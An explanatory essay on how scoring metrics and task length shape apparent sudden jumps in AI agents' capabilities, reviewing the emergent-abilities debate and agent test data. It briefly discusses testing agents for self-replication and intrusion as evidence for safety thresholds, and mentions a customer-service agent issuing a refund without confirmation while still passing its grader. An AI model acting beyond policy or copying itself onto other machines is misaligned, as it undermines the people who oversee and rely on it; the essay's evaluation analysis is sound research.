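# How the choice of metric affects apparent jumps in AI agents' capabilities

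## What do agent tests measure, and what counts as a sudden jump?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can act over many steps. Developers and public institutes test agents on long tasks such as repairing software, breaking into a practice computer network, or copying a model onto new machines without human help. Scores on these tests sometimes climb from near zero to high within a generation or two of models. Part of that climb may reflect a real change in the agents, and part may come from how testers reduce many steps to a single number. Telling the two apart requires knowing what a test records and what "sudden" could mean.

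### One task, several scores

*Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), defines an agent as something that acts, observes the effect and uses the feedback to adapt. An agent consists of a model and a harness, which is ordinary code that builds the model's prompts, passes its commands to tools such as a web browser, and returns the results to the model until the task ends. Any agent test therefore measures the model and the harness together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out.

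Suppose a tester asks an agent to move a small online shop to a new server. The agent has to complete ten steps, each of which depends on the ones before it: log in to a hosting company, rent a server, install the basic software, copy the shop's files, copy its database, set new passwords, connect the payment service, point the web address at the new machine, switch on backups, and complete a test purchase. One attempt at the whole task is a run, which other authors call a "trial" or "sample". A collection of such tasks is a task suite.

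Reading the full record of every run takes too long, so testers usually write an automatic grader, a script that inspects the result after each run. For the shop, the script could place an order at the web address and look for it in the new database. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) grades customer-service agents this way. Its grader awards 1 if the database at the end of the conversation matches the one correct final database and the agent gave the customer the necessary information, and 0 otherwise. The steps the agent took don't affect the score. This makes grading fast and objective, but an agent that breaks the shop's policy by issuing a refund without asking the customer to confirm can still score 1.

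Agents behave differently from one run to the next, so the tester repeats the task. In five runs, for example, the agent might complete 4, 6, 7, 9 and 10 of the ten steps.

- Under all-or-nothing scoring, only the last run counts. The agent scores 1 out of 5, or 20%.
- Under milestone scoring, the tester records each step as reached or not. The agent reached 36 of 50, or 72%.
- Under best-of-five scoring, one success is enough, and the agent scores 100%.

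A tester who required all five runs to succeed would report 0%. These figures all correctly describe the same five runs, but they measure different things. A shop owner who can make only one attempt cares about the 20%, while an engineer who wants to know where the agent gets stuck learns more from the milestones.

### pass@1, pass@k and pass^k

Three standard measures specify exactly how repeated runs affect a score. Let p be the chance that one run of a given task succeeds, and suppose the runs are independent.

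- **pass@1** is the chance that a single run succeeds: pass@1 = p.
- **pass@k** is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds: pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.
- **pass^k**, read "pass hat k", is the chance that all k runs succeed: pass^k = pᵏ.

If the shop-moving agent's true success rate is p = 0.2, its pass@5 is 67% and its pass^5 is 0.03%. In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, Milletarì and Kundu (2026) explain that the first metric measures whether retries can rescue the task, while the second measures whether success is consistently reproducible.

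In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) used pass@k for short programs, where unit tests can identify a working program among a hundred failures. They interpreted pass@k as the best of k attempts, chosen by an oracle that has seen the tests. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k for jobs like customer service, where nobody can discard the failed attempts.

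A tester never knows p and has to estimate these quantities from a limited number of runs. Chen and colleagues consider every way to pick k of the recorded runs and calculate the share that include at least one success. In the shop example, one of five runs succeeded. Four of the ten possible pairs include that run, so the estimate of pass@2 is 40%. Putting the observed 20% success rate into the formula gives 36%, but Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut is biased.

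To score a whole suite, testers calculate each measure for every task and then average the results. The order matters because tasks differ in difficulty. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports 20 runs on each of 507 business tasks, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had a pass@1 of 46%, a pass@20 of 85% and a pass^20 of 12%. If the model had had a 46% chance of success on every task, its pass^20 would have been about one in five million. But it succeeded in all 20 runs on 44 tasks and in none on 77, so the 46% average includes both tasks that it nearly always completes and tasks that it almost never does.

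### Emergent abilities: sharp and unpredictable

The vocabulary for sudden jumps is older than most agent tests. It comes from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), which studied models that answered questions in a single pass. The paper calls an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". One example is arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and then improved steeply at about 2 × 10²² operations. Google's LaMDA models improved in the same way at about 10²³.

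Wei and colleagues drew a consequence from their definition: nobody could have predicted such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models. So the idea has two parts, which Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, separate by name. Sharpness means that the ability goes from absent to present almost at once. Unpredictability means that it does so at a scale which nobody could foresee. (Their own argument is that the researcher's choice of metric produces much of the apparent sharpness.)

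Sharpness and unpredictability can occur separately. *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), a post by the computer scientist Boaz Barak on the blog Windows on Theory, compares a model to an athlete in training. The height the athlete can jump grows steadily, while the chance of clearing a one-metre hurdle rises sharply over a short period. A coach who measures jump height every week could predict that sharp rise. Conversely, an ability could improve slowly over many model generations from a starting point that no one had forecast.

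In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, a later defence of the idea, Wei accepts as reasonable the objection that the curve might turn out smooth with enough models of closely spaced sizes. Wei replies that scores below the threshold are flat, so they can't be used to predict when the rise will begin. Some of GPT-4's results were predictable from models with less than a thousandth of its compute, Wei notes, while other behaviours are hard to predict even from a model with half. Wei is defending the claim that these abilities are unpredictable, which would hold even if every curve proved gradual.

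Researchers have not agreed on what counts as evidence of emergence. The review *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) says that the studies it covers never define emergence precisely, and questions whether a curve that looks discontinuous is enough to establish it.

### Sharp along which axis?

How steep a curve is depends on what its horizontal axis measures. Suppose that the agent in the shop task has the same chance r, its per-step reliability, of getting each of the ten steps right if the earlier steps went well. Its chance of end-to-end success is then r¹⁰. Suppose also, for illustration, that every fourfold increase in training compute halves the chance of failing a step, and that developers release one model a year with four times the compute of the last. The table gives the distance between 10% and 90% success on each axis.

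| Horizontal axis | At 10% success | At 90% success | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-step reliability | 79.4% | 99.0% | about 20 percentage points |
| Per-step failure rate | 20.6% | 1.0% | about a 20-fold fall |
| Training compute | 1 unit | 385 units | 385-fold |
| Logarithm (base 10) of compute | 0 | 2.6 | 2.6 tenfold steps |
| Release date | year 0 | year 4.3 | 4.3 years |

Every row describes the same agents. On a chart with a linear compute axis that ends at 385 units, success passes 50% at about 9 units, inside the first 3% of the chart's width, so the curve appears to rise almost vertically and then stay nearly flat. On a logarithmic compute axis, the same curve rises gradually. Plotted by release date, the yearly scores are 10%, 34%, 59%, 77% and 88%, which few people would call a jump. A tester who saw only every second model would see the score rise from 10% to 59% in one step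 and might well call that a jump.

Wei and colleagues faced the same choice and plotted training compute on a logarithmic axis. Wei later defended this by arguing that developers scale up by multiplying. Google's PaLM models, for instance, had 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Redrawing the arithmetic results on a linear axis still left a spike between the GPT-3 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

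Size and compute are imperfect measures of ability. Wei and colleagues list 14 tasks on which PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance while GPT-3 with 175 billion and LaMDA with 137 billion did not, although PaLM had also used less compute. Better training data may explain the difference. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) replaces size with pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, and calls an ability emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. Some tasks in that study still show a threshold when performance is plotted against loss.

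Agent results are mostly reported by release date. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, plots the best score so far against the date. On its hour-long software tasks, success rose from under 5% in late 2023 to over 40% by 2025. Plotting by date suits anyone who has to plan, but it combines the effects of changes in compute, data, training methods and harnesses. A steep rise could mean that abilities appear abruptly as these inputs improve, or that abilities grow gradually and developers improved the inputs quickly.

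### A working measure of sharpness

From here on, sharpness means the amount of underlying improvement, along a named axis, that takes success from 10% to 90%. The smaller the amount, the sharper the rise. Biochemists grade molecular switches in much the same way, by comparing the inputs that produce 10% and 90% of the maximum response. *Ultrasensitivity in signaling cascades revisited* labels these inputs EC10 and EC90. As a rough benchmark, a simple saturating response, in which an input x gives an output of x/(1 + x), needs an 81-fold increase in input to cover that range. The shop task is sharper than this when measured by its per-step failure rate (20-fold), but much less sharp when measured by compute (385-fold).

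The two cut-offs keep the measure away from the ends of the scale, where test results are least reliable. Near zero, a few runs cannot distinguish an agent that rarely succeeds from one that never does. Near 100%, a few faulty tasks can hold down the score of a perfect agent. But the lower cut-off also leaves out the early part of a rise. In the shop example, the model released one year before the 10% model would succeed in 0.5% of runs. A tester who ran it twenty times would have about a 90% chance of seeing no success, yet a model released two years later would score 34%. The 10%-to-90% measure therefore needs to be reported with the number of runs the tester made. It also covers only how sharp a rise was, not whether anyone could have forecast it from earlier results.

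Sharpness matters most for tests of autonomy and self-replication (the ability of a model to copy itself onto other computers) because it determines how much warning a low score gives. Testers use low scores as evidence of safety. The AI Security Institute built its RepliBench suite from the component skills of replication because a model that cannot do all of them probably cannot replicate on its own. Many developers' safety policies rest on similar evidence. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates models, counts twelve developers with published policies and lists capability thresholds that call for new protections among the common elements. Google DeepMind (2025) states that it applies protections before a model reaches such a threshold, which requires some idea of how far away the threshold is. A score of 10% leaves time to prepare if the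 climb to 90% takes four yearly releases, but if it takes one, the next model may already be past the threshold when testers first see it. Scores on the institute's self-replication tests rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, although the institute judged at the time that models were unlikely to succeed outside controlled settings.

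## How can the choice of metric create a jump?

If a grader accepts only perfect answers, a model's score can jump even when the model is improving steadily. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo made the best-known case for this in their 2023 paper on emergent abilities. They were considering short answers that a model writes in a single pass, such as the digits of a sum.

### From smooth loss to a steep score

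Language models write in tokens, which are words, parts of words or short runs of digits. At each position, a model gives every possible token a probability. Its loss there is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct token, so the loss is close to zero when that probability is close to one. Within one family of models, the average loss falls smoothly as the models get larger. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo derive a jump from that smooth fall as follows.

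1. Let N be the number of parameters, c a positive constant and α a negative one. The loss per token is loss(N) = (N/c)ᵅ. This power law is only an illustration, and any smooth decline would do.
2. Undoing the logarithm gives the chance of getting one token right: p(N) = exp(−loss(N)). It rises smoothly towards 1.
3. An exact-match grader uses all-or-nothing scoring: all L tokens of the answer must be right. If errors at different positions are independent, accuracy(N) ≈ p(N)ᴸ = exp(−L × (N/c)ᵅ).

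A grader could instead use token edit distance, the number of tokens one must add, delete or replace to correct the answer. Its expected value is about L × (1 − p(N)), so it falls linearly as the per-token chance of being correct rises. The table compares the two graders on five-token answers for an invented family of models whose loss falls fourfold with every tenfold increase in size.

| Parameters | Loss per token | One token right | All five right | Expected wrong tokens |
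|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 3.2 | 4% | 0.00001% | 4.8 |
| 1 billion | 0.8 | 45% | 1.8% | 2.8 |
| 10 billion | 0.2 | 82% | 37% | 0.9 |
| 100 billion | 0.05 | 95% | 78% | 0.2 |

Going from 100 million to 1 billion parameters reduces the expected number of errors by two, the largest reduction in the table, but exact match barely changes. The next increase in size reduces expected errors by slightly less, yet raises exact match from 2% to 37%.

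Small tests and missing models exaggerate such a rise, as they did for the shop-moving agent. A test's resolution, the smallest nonzero success rate it can measure, is one divided by the number of questions. With 50 questions, the 1-billion-parameter model would score exactly zero about 40% of the time.

Longer answers delay the rise in accuracy without making it steeper on a logarithmic size axis. For any answer length, accuracy goes from 10% to 90% when loss falls about 22-fold, which in this family takes about 170 times as many parameters. But reaching a given accuracy on five-token answers takes a model about 14 times as large as on one-token answers. The flat early part of the five-token curve therefore falls among the models that researchers plot, while for one-token answers it falls among models so small that researchers don't test them.

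Multiple-choice tests can produce a jump even when the answer is a single token. The usual grade is 1 if the model gives its highest probability to the correct option and 0 otherwise. With two options, a model whose probability for the correct one rises from 49% to 51% goes from 0 to 1 on that question. The Brier score avoids this jump by adding up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the right values, which are 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. A lower score is better.

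Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo acknowledge that token errors are not independent and that a model's error rate varies from token to token. They defend the formula by arguing that its curves resemble the published ones.

### Rescoring the same answers

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo's cleanest evidence comes from arithmetic tests on four models in OpenAI's GPT-3 family, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. After two worked examples, the models had to multiply two-digit numbers or add four-digit ones. The researchers graded the same outputs in two ways. On answers of four or five digits, exact-match scores showed the familiar jump, while token edit distance improved steadily with model size. Since the outputs were identical, only the grading can explain the difference.

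They also generated more test questions to check whether the small models' scores were really zero. All four models beat chance, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers grew longer, as the formula predicts. But they tested only four models, with none between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, so the results would not show a sudden change within that range.

The researchers could not query many other model families, so they used published results on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language tasks. They calculated an emergence score for each combination of task, metric and model family. The score is the gap between the best and worst results divided by the typical change from one model size to the next, so a high score means that most of the gain came in one jump. At most 5 of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics showed possible emergence. In a list of emergent abilities that Jason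 Wei had compiled by hand, more than 92% of the cases appeared under one of two metrics, multiple-choice grade or exact string match.

The 92% figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of BIG-Bench tasks use those two metrics. If most do, most jumps would appear under them even if the choice of metric had no effect. Rescoring gives better evidence here too. BIG-Bench holds the outputs of Google's LaMDA models, whose jumps under multiple-choice grade disappeared when the researchers applied the Brier score to the same tasks. The researchers also warn that some jumps would appear by chance, because 220 tasks, 40 metrics and 10 model families make nearly 90,000 combinations (the paper's figure of about a million looks like a mistake).

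Finally, the researchers tried to create jumps in networks that process images, where they knew of no reported jumps. They trained autoencoders, which compress a picture and then rebuild it, and found that the average rebuilding error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the pictures with an error below a set threshold, the count rose abruptly for some thresholds. Networks that classify handwritten characters produced a similar jump when the researchers counted only runs of several characters classified correctly. These experiments show that the choice of metric can be enough to create a jump, but not that it created the jumps in language models. The relevant evidence for that is the rescored arithmetic and LaMDA results.

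### What the authors did not claim

The paper's claims became more cautious between versions. The May 2023 preprint calls the choice of metric "likely wholly responsible" for emergent abilities. The published version changes this to "possibly responsible for some claimed emergent abilities" and adds a section on limitations. There the authors say they have not shown that language models cannot have emergent abilities. They also note that they could not query several of the models in dispute, and that the best metric may depend on human preferences, which might themselves have thresholds.

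They also allow that some jumps may be real. One hypothesis they discuss is that a model learns many separate small skills from text, and that a task becomes possible once the model is large enough to have learned every skill the task requires.

Schaeffer went further in *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, saying of artificial general intelligence that "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming". The experiments don't support a claim that strong, because they explain the scores of existing models and none of them forecast the score of a model that hadn't been trained yet.

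### A threshold that survives the Brier score

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, by Du and colleagues, presents the most direct challenge. They trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them on 12 datasets. For three of the models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, they also tested versions saved at regular intervals during training. On eight datasets, scores improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four, all three models stayed at the level of random guessing until loss fell to about 2.2, then improved. These were MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions from many subjects), its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of a set of school mathematics problems.

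Du and colleagues then replaced accuracy on MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous measures, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score, and the loss threshold remained. The Brier score improved before the threshold, but they argue that this improvement does not reflect learning about the questions. With four options, a model that always puts all its probability on option A has an average Brier score of 1.5, while one that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75. Neither has learned anything about the questions, so only a score below 0.75 is progress, and the models did not get below it until loss reached the threshold.

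They apply the same test to the LaMDA results. If Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo divided each Brier score by the number of options, guessing would score between 0.16 and 0.25 on the four plotted tasks, and only the largest LaMDA model did better than that. In that case, the smooth curves mostly show small models becoming less confident in wrong answers, and the ability still appears only at the largest size. This undercuts the LaMDA result but not the arithmetic result, which did not rely on the Brier score.

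However, Du and colleagues found a flat stretch followed by a gradual climb. This is better evidence for unpredictability, the part of the idea that Wei defends, than for sharpness.

Later work by Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) also found limits to the Brier score. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* tracked individual multiple-choice questions across five model families. It first measured the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the correct answer out of everything it could write. On a typical benchmark, the correlation between this measure and training compute was above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. When only the probability on the listed options was counted, as in multiple-choice metrics, that share fell to about 40%. Switching to the Brier score did not restore these correlations, and switching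 to accuracy weakened them further.

Multiple-choice grades are hard to predict because they depend on the probabilities a model gives the wrong options as well as the correct one. Suppose a model gives the correct option a 40% probability. It answers correctly if it spreads the other 60% evenly over three wrong options, but fails if it puts all 60% on one of them. Forecasting the grade therefore requires forecasting the probability of each wrong option, which also changes with scale. A continuous metric can remove a sharp threshold from the scoring without making the result predictable.

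### Two clusters of training runs

All these studies draw a curve through the scores of models that developers mostly trained only once. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small models hundreds of times, changing only the random seed, which sets a model's starting values and the order of its training data. In one experiment, they trained 200 models at each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers.

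At many sizes, the results formed two clusters, one of models that had learned a method that worked on longer numbers and one of models that had not. Few models fell in between. As size increased, the most common result jumped from failure to success. The share of models with more than 20% accuracy rose more gradually, as did the average accuracy within that group, although highly successful models first appeared abruptly when the networks reached three layers. A researcher who trained one model per size could therefore see either a sudden jump or steady improvement, depending on the random seed.

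Zhao and colleagues still found two clusters when they rescored each answer by the loss on its worst token, a continuous measure, so exact-match grading did not create the clusters. But a single bad token still determines an answer's score under this measure. Their experiment with a larger model avoids this weakness by using ordinary loss. They took Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, randomly reset its last layers 80 times, and retrained it each time on news text mixed with 10% MMLU questions. Loss on MMLU again split into two groups. However, the models in the lower group had mainly failed to learn the answer format, and many in the upper group did little better than guessing, so the split reflects whether models learned to answer A, B, C or D more than it reflects their knowledge.

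This result doesn't fully support either side of the debate. Individual models made real jumps that no change of metric removed, but the chance of such a jump changed gradually with model size. To forecast the next model's performance, a researcher would need to estimate both the chance that training succeeds and the score if it does. Researchers can rarely afford to train even a second copy of the largest models to make these estimates.

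### Tasks that still jump

The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) collects further objections. It lists four tasks on which performance jumped even under metrics with partial credit: a modified form of arithmetic, questions about the periodic table, translation from French to English, and transliteration with the phonetic alphabet. The first two are weaker evidence, because the survey also reports that their jumps disappeared when BIG-Bench's creators used smoother metrics. Whether those two tasks show a jump therefore seems to depend on which form of partial credit is used.

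A metric that gives partial credit can still change sharply. The survey cites a jump in French-to-English translation under BLEU, which counts the word sequences a translation shares with a reference, as an example of a jump under a continuous metric. But BLEU multiplies its results for sequences of one, two, three and four words, so a translation with no matching four-word sequence can score zero even if many shorter sequences match. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo show in simulations that BLEU falls steeply when the error rate per token rises only slightly.

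Berti and colleagues also dispute the arithmetic result. The sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724. A model that answers 2724 has only one token wrong but is off by 7,000, so token edit distance may favor answers that look right over answers that are numerically close. This is a fair criticism of what the metric measures, and many calculator users would accept only the exact sum. But it doesn't refute the claim that the models' digits became steadily more accurate.

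When Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo added test data, they plotted accuracy on a logarithmic axis, where the rise looks smooth. Berti and colleagues object that accuracy on longer answers still goes from under 10% to nearly 100% at the top of the size range, and ask why that is not a jump. Both descriptions fit the formula. The logarithm of accuracy equals −L times the loss, so it must be as smooth as the loss, while accuracy itself climbs steeply. The added data showed that the small models' accuracy was above zero, which makes the rise easier to foresee, but exact-answer accuracy still rises just as steeply.

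The survey's last criticism is that the cut-off for the BIG-Bench emergence score, which it gives as 100, is too high. Four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get an emergence score of only 8.5, although most people would call the rise from 20% to 90% a leap. With a lower cut-off, more than 5 of the 39 metrics might qualify.

Berti and colleagues describe a study by Gu and colleagues that provides better evidence for real jumps. Gu's team mixed invented biographies into a large body of web text. Models memorised almost none of the facts until their size, or the proportion of biographies, passed a certain threshold. The transition appeared in the loss itself, which the mirage argument assumes to be smooth.

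### From short answers to agents

The argument about grading applies to agents with little change. It requires only a task whose parts must all go right and a grader that ignores partial success, and it doesn't depend on tokens or a scaling law. An agent's steps can therefore take the place of a model's digits. A pass mark has the same effect on a graded report as on a reconstructed image. Resolution matters more for agents, because a run that lasts hours costs far more than one arithmetic problem, so testers can do fewer runs.

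The assumption that underlying progress is smooth is harder to apply to agents. The GPT-3 models formed a single family, and Du and colleagues held text, tokens and architecture fixed, but successive agents differ in all of these. Du and colleagues caution that losses are not directly comparable between models trained on different text, and that further training on instructions can raise scores on MMLU and school mathematics without new pre-training. Changes to an agent's harness can also cause jumps. If a developer gives an agent a working web browser, a step that always failed may start to succeed, and no choice of metric will smooth out that change.

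Berti and colleagues report that Sun and Wang examined 1,186 language models on six benchmarks and 4,569 on six harder ones, and found no sharp transition with size on any of the twelve. But these results pool many different models, so the curve could be smooth even if each family jumped at a different size.

The independence assumption is already false for the digits of a sum, and it is a rougher approximation for an agent's steps. A sum has one correct string of digits, and a wrong digit stays wrong. An agent can notice an error, undo it and try another route, so a wrong command need not ruin the run. But one early misunderstanding can ruin everything after it.

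Rescoring still works if testers keep full records of each run. They can score the same runs by end-to-end success and by the share that reached each milestone, then compare the results. If per-step reliability rose steadily over several generations while end-to-end success jumped, the scoring explains much of the jump. If agents went from almost never reaching a milestone to almost always reaching it within a single generation, the agent itself changed abruptly, and testers can see from the records at which step.

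## Why does success on long tasks seem to arrive all at once?

A long task gives an agent many chances to fail, so a small improvement at every step can turn almost certain failure into almost certain success. If the agent has the same reliability p at each of n steps, its chance of completing the whole task is S = pⁿ. This is the formula for exact-match answers, with steps in place of tokens. To reach a given success rate S, the agent needs a per-step reliability equal to the nth root of S.

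| Steps in the task | p for 10% success | p for 50% success | p for 90% success | Distance from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 75.0% | 91.7% | 98.7% | 23.7 points |
| 32 | 93.1% | 97.9% | 99.7% | 6.6 points |
| 128 | 98.2% | 99.5% | 99.9% | 1.7 points |

An agent whose per-step reliability improves from 93.1% to 99.7% goes from 10% to 90% success on the 32-step task. On the eight-step task, the same improvement takes it from 56% to 97%. So success does rise more steeply with per-step reliability on longer tasks. But percentage points are a poor measure of improvement near the top of the scale. Going from 98% to 99% halves the number of errors, while going from 50% to 51% reduces them by only 2%.

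### Counting errors instead of successes

We can define the per-step error rate as e = −ln p. For a reliable agent, e is almost the same as the chance of failing a step (if p is 99%, that chance is 1% and e is 1.005%). The formula becomes S = exp(−n × e).

If the error rate e is steady, an agent can expect to make n × e fatal errors on a task of length n. This product is the cumulative hazard, which equals −ln S, where S is the probability of success. A success rate of 10% corresponds to 2.3 expected fatal errors, and 90% to 0.105. As with exact-match answers, raising success from 10% to 90% therefore requires a 22-fold fall in the error rate, or about 4.5 halvings, regardless of the task's length.

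When an agent's per-step error rate halves, its new success rate on a long task is the square root of the old one. With successive halvings, an agent that starts at 1% goes to 10%, 32%, 56%, 75% and 87%. The most a single halving can add is 25 percentage points, when success rises from 25% to 50%.

Suppose, as in the shop example, that developers release one model a year and that each makes half as many errors per step as the last. Success on a 32-step task would reach 10% two years later than on an eight-step task, but the rise from 10% to 90% would take the same four and a half years on both. When success is plotted against error or compute on a logarithmic axis, adding steps delays the rise without making it steeper, just as adding tokens does.

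Task length can explain why a score stays near zero through several generations of improving agents, and why testers who watch only that score are surprised when it moves, but not why the score then rises quickly from one generation to the next. Going from 5% to 60% takes about a sixfold fall in the error rate, whether the task has 8 steps or 800. If an agent's score rises that much in one generation, either its errors became about six times rarer or the formula doesn't describe the task.

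*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula to calculate how long a task an agent can complete. At a required success rate s, an agent with per-step accuracy p can manage ln(s)/ln(p) steps. With s set to 50%, that is about 69 steps for an agent that is 99% accurate per step and 693 for one that is 99.9% accurate. The paper argues that progress on short tests can therefore appear to stall while agents are still improving quickly on long tasks. For the achievable length to double six times, from one step to 64, per-step accuracy has to rise from 50% to 71%, 84%, 92%, 96%, 98% and then 99%, with each gain smaller than the last.

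### A chain of equal steps or one hard step

The 22-fold result can hold even when some steps are harder than others. The steps' error rates add up over a task, so if they all fall by the same proportion, the total does too. The result doesn't hold when one step causes most of the failures and improves at a different pace from the rest.

Two agents might each move the online shop successfully in 20% of runs. Suppose the first gets each of the ten steps right 85% of the time, while the second is 99.9% reliable on nine steps but connects the payment service only 20% of the time. If a developer halves both agents' error rates on every step except payments, the first agent's success rate rises to about 42% and the second's stays at about 20%. If the developer then raises the second agent's reliability on payments to 99.9%, its success rate jumps to 99%.

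That leap would be a real change in the agent. The payment step could also improve slowly, and the score for the whole task would then follow that step's learning curve. Either way, the number of other steps has almost no effect on how steeply the whole-task score rises.

Repeated runs of the same task give some indication of which picture is closer to the truth. If an agent has a moderate chance of slipping at any of many steps, luck decides each run, and the runs often have different outcomes. If one obstacle decides the outcome, and the agent either can or cannot get past it, the runs all end the same way. Ruiqi Zhao's *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian of METR's tests, in which agents attempted the same tasks several times. An agent's runs at a task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs had been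 independent. This doesn't prove that there was a single obstacle, since an agent can also succeed every time because every step is easy for it. But it means that which task the agent is given matters more, and luck less, than a model based on task length alone would suggest.

### Why a suite's score rises more slowly

Testers usually report the average over a suite of tasks, which makes the curve less steep. Suppose a suite has four tasks with 8, 32, 128 and 512 steps, and an agent has the same error rate on every step. Its success rate on each task rises from 10% to 90% when the error rate falls 22-fold, but this happens at lower error rates for longer tasks. The average rises from 10% to 90% only when the error rate falls 180-fold, or 7.5 halvings, and no single halving raises it by more than about 12 points.

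*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses a statistical model that places AI models and benchmarks on a common scale and gives each benchmark a slope parameter, which reflects how widely its tasks vary in difficulty. The average score on a suite of similarly difficult tasks will rise steeply even if agents improve steadily, while the average on a more varied suite can rise gently even as individual tasks go from almost impossible to routine. A sudden rise in a varied suite's average score is therefore stronger evidence of a large change in the agents than the same rise in the success rate on one task.

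### Does a steady error rate fit real agents?

The best-known application of the exponential formula to agents comes from Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* Ord measured the length of a task by the time a human would need for it, rather than by the number of steps. If an agent's risk of failure is the same for each minute of that time, the agent has a half-life, which is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent that completes half of its one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of its two-hour tasks.

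Ord drew such curves over METR's results for six agents on a suite of 170 tasks, mostly in software and research engineering. They fitted about as well as METR's own curves, with one adjustable number instead of two, although Ord didn't run a formal statistical comparison. The model also predicts that the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time is 32% of the length at which it succeeds half the time. METR's estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 25%, which Ord considered close enough given the noise.

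METR found that the 50% length doubled about every seven months. In Ord's model, this means the error rate per minute halves every seven months, so success on any given task would take about 31 months to climb from 10% to 90%. That is fast, but with several model releases a year, the rise would not look like a single jump.

The people who attempted METR's tasks did not fit the constant-risk model. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so the model implies a success rate of about 6% at twelve hours, but their actual rate was still above 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at repairing their mistakes, or that the data may have mixed people of different ability.

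Hamilton (2026) then fitted the results with a Weibull curve, which has an extra parameter for whether risk changes as a task goes on. A value of 1 means constant risk, and lower values mean that risk falls. The value was below 1 for every model (between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones) and about 0.37 for humans. Ord accepted this result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) and withdrew the constant-risk hypothesis. With a value of 0.6, success falls from 90% to 10% over a 170-fold range of task lengths, compared with 22-fold under constant risk, so the curve is much flatter.

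Zhao's paper shows why that conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose half of the tasks of every length are risky, with a half-life of 10 minutes, and half are safer, with a half-life of 160 minutes. The agent would complete 73% of ten-minute tasks. If we fitted a single constant risk to that figure, we would predict success on fewer than 1% of 160-minute tasks, but the agent would complete 25% of them, almost all from the safer half. An analyst who saw only the averages would conclude that the agent becomes less likely to fail as it works through a task, although its risk is constant within every task. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao proved that a mixture of constant risks can reproduce Hamilton's declining curves exactly, along with many of the curves that METR fits.

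Repeated runs can test whether an agent's risk of failure is constant within each task. If it is, the agent is as likely to succeed twice at a task as to succeed once at a task twice as long. The curve for two successes out of two (pass^2) should then be the single-run curve shifted by one doubling of task length, whatever the mixture of tasks. A larger shift would suggest that risk falls during a task, and a smaller shift that it rises. If the agent solved each task either every time or never, the curve would not shift.

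When Zhao applied this test to METR's data, no model's shift was clearly larger than one doubling, so the evidence for falling risk disappeared. For the five most capable models in METR's older data release, the shift was clearly smaller than one doubling. In the newer release, nine of the ten most capable models had a shift clearly below one doubling on the full set of tasks, but none did on the tasks METR had timed with human testers.

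A small shift may occur because errors compound within a run, or because a task's difficulty for an agent grows faster than the time a human needs. Distinguishing these explanations would require testing the same task at several lengths. The sharpness of the rise also depends on the data used. On Zhao's median estimate for the newer release, success on a typical task would rise from 10% to 90% when the agent's time horizon, the task length it can handle at a given success rate, grows about eightfold. On tasks whose human times METR had only estimated, the figure is about 21-fold, almost the same as under constant risk.

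### Multiplying measured steps

The formula holds even if errors aren't independent, because per-step reliability is the chance that a step succeeds given that the earlier steps did. Multiplying these chances gives the end-to-end success rate by definition. But testers rarely know these conditional figures. If they test each step separately and multiply the results, they have to assume that errors are independent.

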